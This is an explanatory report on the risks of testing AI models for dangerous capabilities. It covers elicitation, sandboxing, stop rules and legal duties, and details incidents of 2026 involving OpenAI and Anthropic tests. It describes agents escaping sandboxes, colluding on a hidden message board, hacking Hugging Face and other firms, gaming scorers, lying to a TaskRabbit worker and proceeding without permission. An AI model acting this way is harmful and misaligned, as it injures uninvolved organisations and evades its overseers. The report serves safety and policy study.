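# The risks of testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and how the law treats testing before release

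## What a dangerous-capability test is and how running one can do harm

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a person make a weapon. Researchers also call these tests evaluations, or "evals". Developers run them on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually before releasing a model to customers or the public. Government institutes and outside companies run them too. The tests are meant to prevent harm, but running one can also cause harm, which raises a legal question separate from the more familiar one of whether a developer has to test at all.

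*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. A capability test checks, for example, whether a model could write working attack code. A test of its propensities, which the paper calls an alignment evaluation, checks whether the model would use that skill to cause harm. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of a local environment, earn money and run more copies of itself.

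*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. A high score on a hard task does not by itself make a capability dangerous. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is little use to someone with no centrifuges, but it may be more useful to a state with a civilian nuclear programme.

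The developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it, and Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for their work. The British government has tested frontier models since November 2023 through what is now its AI Security Institute. The institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the systems are. Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, but they depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that this access is voluntary, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks.

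Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests at regular intervals during training, before release, and after release whenever the model changed. In practice, most attention went to the weeks before release, but testing is moving earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that developers should at least test a model before their own staff use it widely. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, by May 2026 METR was trying to measure the danger of models that were still secret and used only inside one company.

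### Why a sound test takes protections away

A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example. On a benchmark of software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then tested the same model with different scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its attempts. With that scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

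Evaluators try to close that gap through elicitation, which can mean better prompts, better scaffolding or extra training on the task. However much elicitation they do, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so most evaluations tend to underestimate the danger.

Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. A released product refuses many harmful requests, and filters and monitors catch some of what gets through. If the tester leaves these safeguards on, the test measures them and reveals much less about what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Much of the risk discussion in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) therefore concerns an early version of the model with minimal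 safety measures. That version answered a request for a step-by-step way to launder money without detection, which the launch version declined.

A test may also connect the model to tools that let it act over many steps without a person directing each one. A model set up this way, called an agent, can do things that a model confined to a chat window cannot. One of OpenAI's outside testers linked GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a check of commercial catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were for sale. The tester then tried to order one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why. A chat-only test would not have revealed this weakness in the supply chain, because finding it required a real transaction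 with an outside company.

So the features that make a test informative also remove protections. A model that needs expert handling to do something dangerous will mostly not do it for ordinary users, but elicitation supplies that expertise. Switching off filters removes refusals and monitoring, and tools let the model take actions it could otherwise only describe.

All this happens when the tester knows least about the model. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) contrasts a released product, whose controls developers design around abilities that somebody has already assessed, with a test, which looks for abilities that the controls may never have been tried against. Evaluators have to decide how strong to make the sandbox, the computing environment that isolates the model from other systems, before they have the results they need to make that choice. Better engineering can reduce this circularity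 but probably not remove it. Lu proposes relaxing safeguards only inside the sandbox and keeping an outer boundary in force around it. CSIS argues that, after the recent failures of containment, tests should not try to reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories perfectly.

### How the risk of testing differs from the other risks of a model

METR distinguished several dangers that people often treat as one. Storing a model creates a risk that someone will steal the weights. Using it inside the company gives a few employees a powerful tool in secret, and gives an agent with unintended goals the chance to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. METR thought that something similar could happen even during training. Release adds the risks of malicious customers and mass adoption. A developer can end the risks of public or internal use by withdrawing the model from that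 use, but training is harder to reverse because the weights remain and someone may steal them.

METR did not list testing as a separate danger. Testing could be counted as a kind of internal use, since the same agent may run on the same machines. But an engineer who uses a model to write code wants it to stay within bounds, while in a cyber test its task is to break into a system, often with safeguards off. Testing also exposes different people to harm. Lu points out that these can include organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model. Evaluators can stop a run, but that will not necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or bring back information that has already left.

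Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote in a post reported by Axios that release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He seems to be right about agents that can act on the internet during a test. But he overstates the point if most of the danger comes from misuse by customers, because release enables that misuse.

### The 2023 test of GPT-4 and an early warning

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC tested them for what it called autonomous replication. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) later described a slightly wider version of this ability: acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and adapting to new challenges in the wild.

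ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The component tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding traces on a server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the model was ineffective at replicating. This was weak evidence by the standards of elicitation, because ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version.

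In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed a CAPTCHA solved (the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors) and messaged a TaskRabbit worker, who asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses ARC's full account to show that researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, though many retellings present this as the model's own scheme. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of what GPT-4 would do unprompted, but it shows more clearly how testing can do harm, because the evaluators had arranged for the model to deal with a stranger, who was given a false answer.

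Two months after the release, Shevlane and colleagues listed harm during the test itself among the hazards of evaluation, with the TaskRabbit messages as their example. The ordinary harms they had in mind were things like distress to crowdworkers. In the extreme case, they wrote, a badly managed test of whether a model can proliferate "could end in actual proliferation". They briefly recommended that groups running such tests set up safety protocols where necessary.

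### Four routes to harm

A test can cause harm if the agent acts outside the test, if the test produces hazardous information, if the access it requires exposes the model to theft or misuse, or if a faulty result leads people to think a dangerous model is safe.

An agent can get out of a test environment without anyone telling it to. Evaluators typically give it a goal and leave the method open. If one approach fails, it can plan again, try another tool or write a new one. Lu observes that the real internet may become useful for reaching the goal when the intended route is blocked. The agent doesn't have to be hostile to escape; it only has to keep trying and find a gap in the isolation. In July 2026, three years after the warning by Shevlane and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging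 Face, another AI company. CSIS reports that other models have since escaped controlled cyber tests.

In *Improving the safety of AI evals*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) proposed that evaluators lower this risk by first learning what they can from cooperative models, by asking a well-behaved one to try to escape, and only then moving gradually to adversarial ones. They acknowledged that a cooperative model may not try the things a hostile one would. Another difficulty is that the method assumes evaluators can tell beforehand which models are cooperative.

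Testing can also produce hazardous information. Shevlane and colleagues include in this the results, the datasets of test questions, the elicitation techniques and any model deliberately trained to be dangerous. Even a result alone can be hazardous. They compare it to the nuclear bomb in the 1940s, when, as people have remarked, no secret was more valuable than the knowledge that such a weapon would work. More recently, a client of the evaluation company EquiStamp wanted a harder cyber test in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that to build the test responsibly, his team would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The finished test would contain a small collection of working exploits that could be used as weapons.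 One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would save the money but shift the risk to whoever runs the affected software. Biological uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, raise a similar worry about the instructions they generate.

Giving outside evaluators wider access to a model also creates a security risk. A good outside test may need a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart stress that this special access gives evaluators an advantage over attackers only as long as attackers cannot get the same access. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor, on the same day the company launched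 a limited release. An outside evaluator's login creates the same kind of risk, whether or not that contractor was testing the model.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, examines these threats in *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which compares levels of access with the risks they bring. Access differs greatly between companies and countries. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the report's central finding is that the evaluations meant to catch dangerous models have a serious security problem themselves. Giving outside testers less access is the easy fix, but it makes their tests worse.

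That leads to false reassurance, which causes harm later, to people who never heard of the test. Anyone who relied on the 5% figure for GPT-4 Turbo would have badly misjudged the model, and might also have built too weak a sandbox for the next test. Scores can mislead in other ways. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that score well by reading the answers or exploiting the scoring code. It also warns that an agent can score well while behaving dangerously, which nobody will notice without reading the record of what it did. A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Mckernon and Shovelain add that people may take fewer precautions with a certified model, so a weak certificate could be worse than none.

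Precautions against the other dangers of testing can increase the risk of false reassurance. If an evaluator leaves the model's filters on, cuts off its internet access and limits outsiders' access, an escape or theft becomes less likely, but a misleading result becomes more likely. The most restricted test is therefore not necessarily the safest. Tighter outer containment can reduce this conflict because it need not weaken the model inside.

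### A duty to test and a rule on the test

Car crash tests illustrate the legal distinction between a duty to test and a rule on the test. A law imposes a duty to test if it forbids a manufacturer to sell a new model until someone has driven one into a wall and measured what happens to the dummy. A law that requires the crash to take place on a closed track, behind barriers, with nobody nearby, is a rule on the test. A country can have either law without the other. Few people think about the rule on the test for cars, because the damage stays at the test site. METR uses crash testing to make the related point that testing before sale suits products whose main danger is to the consumer, and that powerful AI models are not such products.

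For AI, the two kinds of law can work against each other. A duty to test, with no rules on how to do it, leads to more tests, and if the law requires thorough ones, to more runs with strong elicitation and safeguards off. If the law regulates how tests are run but doesn't require them, testing becomes slower and more expensive for developers, who remain free to skip it. Shevlane and colleagues asked policymakers to impose a duty, in the form of mandatory external audits of highly capable models, but relied on evaluators' own protocols to keep the tests themselves safe. A law that starts to apply when a model reaches the market may regulate the product strictly, but it takes effect after the pre-release tests are over.

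## OpenAI's July 2026 test and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a routine test of how well its models could attack software when agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the agents before the intrusion began. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates many events to the minute. Readers can compare what staff knew on a given day with what they decided.

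### The benchmark, the models and the sandbox

The test used ExploitGym, a new benchmark released on 11 May, according to the software developer Willison (2026). In each of its capture-the-flag tasks, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those probably had no solution. A benchmark needs tasks that current models can't solve in order to measure later improvement, but an agent with a large budget, an impossible task and no safe way to give up has a reason to look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, says that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident were among the 198 unsolved ones.

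Two models took part. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, only a few employees used it, and the company never planned to release it. OpenAI sells the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version in the test had fewer safeguards than the one customers use. A check that applied only to models intended for release would have missed the internal model. METR had warned about this kind of gap in 2025.

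OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, the standing instructions for its products to stay within bounds, or a review system in which a second model checks risky actions. It also didn't use its monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, although they covered many training runs and most of the coding that agents did inside the company. Turning off the filters is usual in a capability test, but it is harder to see why OpenAI didn't use the monitors. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't weaken the model, so the only drawback would have been the extra computing.

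Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to communicate with the others. Because agents sometimes need to install software, OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a commercial package service that the company hosted on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, and many runs shared one login to it. The agents got out of their sandboxes by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, some of which were previously unknown.

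### From the first signs to the restart

A stop rule sets in advance what ends a run, who must end it and what must happen before anyone restarts it. It is most useful when the people on duty can think of an innocent explanation for what they see, as OpenAI's staff probably could for much of May and June.

The first signs appeared during training on 8 May, when an agent that needed files it could not reach for its task tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in the service asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. That same day other agents, which had some web access, created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that people had accidentally made public. Around that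 time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

OpenAI found no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face was connected with the July intrusion. The failure to act in May still mattered, because OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Some of that probing earned a reward. A stop rule would have had to cover training as well as testing, and treat an unauthorised connection as sufficient reason to halt, even if no one had been harmed. It would also have had to require the team that saw the activity to report it to those in charge of security. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the next emergency, in early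 July, did not know about the message board or what it meant.

By late June the same behaviour had appeared in an ExploitGym test. Agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. The next day a security tool flagged a scan of the research network, and responders traced the scan to the test. They also saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

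The report gives no reason for that advice. One plausible explanation is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alarm can look like a sign that the test is working. A stop rule for a cyber test therefore has to depend on the target, ending the run if agents attack anything other than their assigned practice system. Such a rule would have required the staff to stop the test on 27 June, since they already knew that agents were working outside their assigned targets. Stopping then would have been a day too late to keep the agents from gaining administrator rights, but it might well have prevented what followed. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code inside the service dates from 29 June, and they kept that control until 4 July.

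Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the package service. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they built a replacement, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

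The restart is harder to defend than any other decision OpenAI has described. In May the agents had been in training, and in June somebody could still have taken the scan for normal test activity. By 7 July the company knew that agents under test had seized part of its research infrastructure. Yet after two days of repairs it gave a new set of agents access to a rebuilt version of the same service, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. A rule on restarting could have required a test attack on the rebuilt service before agents used it again, working monitors on every run, and approval from someone who had seen the reports from both May and July.

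### The intrusion and the week before OpenAI noticed

On the evening of 8 July an agent set up a new message board. The next day agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to reach other systems. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them with the rest. The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems ran from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

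OpenAI says the monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If a rule had also required the run to stop when the alert came, the monitors would probably have prevented the breach at Hugging Face. They might not have protected the Modal customer, because the agents entered that customer's application almost two days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

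Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Its ExploitGym runs continued. A stop rule could have applied even here if it had included a trigger from outside the company. When another firm reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent, a developer running hacking tests could halt them until it has checked its outgoing traffic. Most developers who did this would find nothing and lose some testing time. But OpenAI had already found agents attacking its own network that month, so the check would have been reasonable.

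Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security tools, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. If that rule had applied on 19 July and someone had received the alert at once, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff would also have needed to know which run to stop, and they did not connect the alert with ExploitGym until later.

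On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that Hugging Face had already done so. Through this exchange, the two companies realised that they were investigating the same event, and OpenAI learned of its part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

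OpenAI took longer to shut down the model than the test. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, but did not report that all work with that family of research models had stopped until 23 July. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A stop rule that covered only the benchmark would have left the model running elsewhere in the company.

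### The damage and its limits

By OpenAI's count, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the units that process datasets for the site's users. The agents took four private code repositories and many credentials, including logins for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. One agent modified a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the proposal was closed before anyone adopted it.

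Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is probably the most important limit on the harm, since a tampered model could have harmed everyone who downloaded it. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but its staff had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and reconstruct about 17,600 logged events. Commercial AI models were little help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model on its own hardware.

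The agents also used a stranger's account on a storage service, which OpenAI does not name, to hold stolen data and tools. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised, although its customer's application was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI says the events did not affect its own customers' data.

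OpenAI also let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The apparent motive was more to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and so fool it on impossible tasks, than to steal the answers.

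Many agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check, so attacking another company could not have improved their scores.

The three unpaid reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and mostly examined events from 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI set that period. The company could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' text, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. The review is therefore good evidence about what the agents did but much weaker evidence about the people supervising them.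 Until official investigators report, the account of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July comes essentially from OpenAI.

### Bad containment or a new capability

Some security specialists thought OpenAI had made a familiar mistake by not containing the test well enough. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, said the agent had cheated to complete its task, and that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless". Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test was "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of its set-up.

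OpenAI accepts that its safeguards fell short but places more emphasis on the models' capabilities. It called the incident a "warning shot" and described it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. Saxe partly agrees. He regards such tests as normal practice but thinks models have become strong enough for a failed test to reach real systems.

Woodward, Casper and Saxe spoke before OpenAI published its full report, and much of what came out later supports the criticism. Many runs shared a login to an internet-connected service. OpenAI had monitors that could have caught the agents but had not switched them on. Staff saw warning signs in May and June. On 19 July the agents got deeper into OpenAI's network through a publicly known flaw, the kind that routine maintenance is meant to fix. OpenAI also found in later experiments that using the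 instructions and software from its consumer product could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

Other facts are hard to explain by carelessness alone. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get through it. When staff closed one route in early July, agents found another within a day or so of the restart. The agents divided the work among hundreds of separate runs, which a sandbox built to hold one agent at a time may not be designed to withstand. They also broke into Hugging Face, whose production systems were unrelated to OpenAI's sandbox.

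Woodward's description of an agent simply doing what it was asked doesn't quite fit the records either. In one passage OpenAI published, an agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's system reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It paused, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. A few agents refused to take part. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who also spoke to Scientific American, called the behaviour rogue in the limited sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he did not assume that the model had developed malicious goals.

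Both readings are partly right, but they explain different stages. New capability explains much of how the agents first escaped. It explains much less of what happened after 5 July, when OpenAI had evidence that agents could take over the package service and let the tests resume anyway. The test was meant to find out how well the models could break into systems, and it had already produced alarming results before the run that harmed Hugging Face began.

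### OpenAI's changes and its pauses in training

OpenAI first removed the package service from the research environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections. Its plan of action then set out two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that compromising one service should no longer be enough for an agent to escape. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

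The 30-minute rule is the plan's closest thing to a stop rule. After a severe alert, responders now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they had to find a reason to stop it. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and a scan like the one on 27 June might not count as one. Staff are only "expected" to pause, and in August OpenAI was still developing an automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which would address the decision of 7 July more directly. All of these measures are company policy, which OpenAI can change.

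OpenAI interrupted its research several times. It wrote on 18 August that, immediately after the incident, it had paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. It also announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two causes, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework, its main document on severe risks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, but smaller training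 runs and tests continued.

The new defences failed within weeks, on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. Its environment was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI paused frontier training again and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The configuration error was fairly ordinary, which suggests that new capabilities don't explain every escape.

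This time, OpenAI attacked its own environment before restarting, using teams of agents to look for ways out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, reports that the agents escaped from virtual machines and found hidden ways for separate agents to communicate. OpenAI had kept a few connections after the July incident for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the problems they found. It says the agents found no route to the internet that was easy to exploit while evading the monitors, but that does not rule out a difficult one.

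OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says its own agents will also test the defences heavily, and that this testing will form part of the safety cases, or written safety arguments, it uses to decide whether training and tests can proceed. The offline copy is close to what Saxe had recommended in July. OpenAI built it within a few months, which suggests that a more isolated test had been feasible before the incident, though perhaps a slower and less realistic one. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was presenting the containment of models during research as a separate safeguard from those for internal use and for release.

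Hugging Face was one of many organisations affected. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored, which is serious because OpenAI's plan depends so heavily on monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

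Outsiders' ability to check such claims became contentious in October, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) connects them with the Hugging Face investigation. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, Korbak said that the company gave his communication with METR as the reason, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI blamed the mishandling of sensitive information and denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reported that the three urged OpenAI in an open letter to keep its promise to host independent auditors permanently, and that the company replied that it was "actively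 finalizing contracts" with outside assessors.

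## Irregular's test environment and the three organisations whose systems Claude entered

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox to reach Hugging Face. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a review that same month found tests in which the models already had internet access. The tests were capture-the-flag tasks in an environment that Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built. Anthropic had told the models in the prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models entered the systems of three real organisations.

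According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the internet connection stayed open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither noticed. The report doesn't explain which company should have closed it, or what each thought the other had done. Checking every route to the internet beforehand would probably have revealed the fault, and live monitoring might have caught it soon after testing began. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

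The prompts made the fault more dangerous. They set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, and the false statement about the internet gave it a reason to treat any real website as part of the exercise. The models kept their usual safety training, but the filters and monitors that Anthropic puts on its released products were off, as OpenAI's were in its own test.

### What the review found

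Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In four of the six, the model had attacked the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its report on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

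All four runs against one organisation involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target without finding the flag, then found the real company and attacked it instead. Across the four runs, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also downloaded users' chat histories and deleted a user's account.

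Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, expecting its fictional target to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. If so, no ordinary users were among them, though any could have installed the package before PyPI's own security systems removed it. Despite the isolation, one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

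The last of the three incidents involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on the task. The model then looked for alternatives, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into a stranger's machine, where it read one person's private information.

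The July review had missed this run because Anthropic, in a hurry to disclose, had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no other case as serious. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, so that finding depends partly on how well one Claude model can judge another's conduct.

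### How the models responded to signs that their targets were real

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic later replayed parts of the transcript and questioned Opus 4.7. The model answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to be there 75% of the time. When asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. When Anthropic added a notice to the website's output that access was forbidden, the share of reruns in which the model kept interacting with the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was reading. A direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely. The model could respond to a lack of permission, but it almost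 never raised the question itself.

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for only about 1% of its actions.

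In other reruns, Anthropic made the signs that the target was real more obvious just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged 88% of the time that the target might be real, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Reminders of the permitted scope also quickly lost their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

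The research model was more careful. It tested at length whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and attacked neighbouring machines that it believed were other competitors' targets. Late in the run, it noticed a real company's name, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

In July Anthropic found it encouraging that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop without prompting, but it also warned that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". That caution was justified, because the models had different tasks and met different clues, and two of them appeared in only one run each. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

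Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point may still stop eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop.

Newer models didn't consistently do better in later tests either. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, but the older Opus 4.7 in only 22%. These rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

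### The claim that the failures were mainly operational

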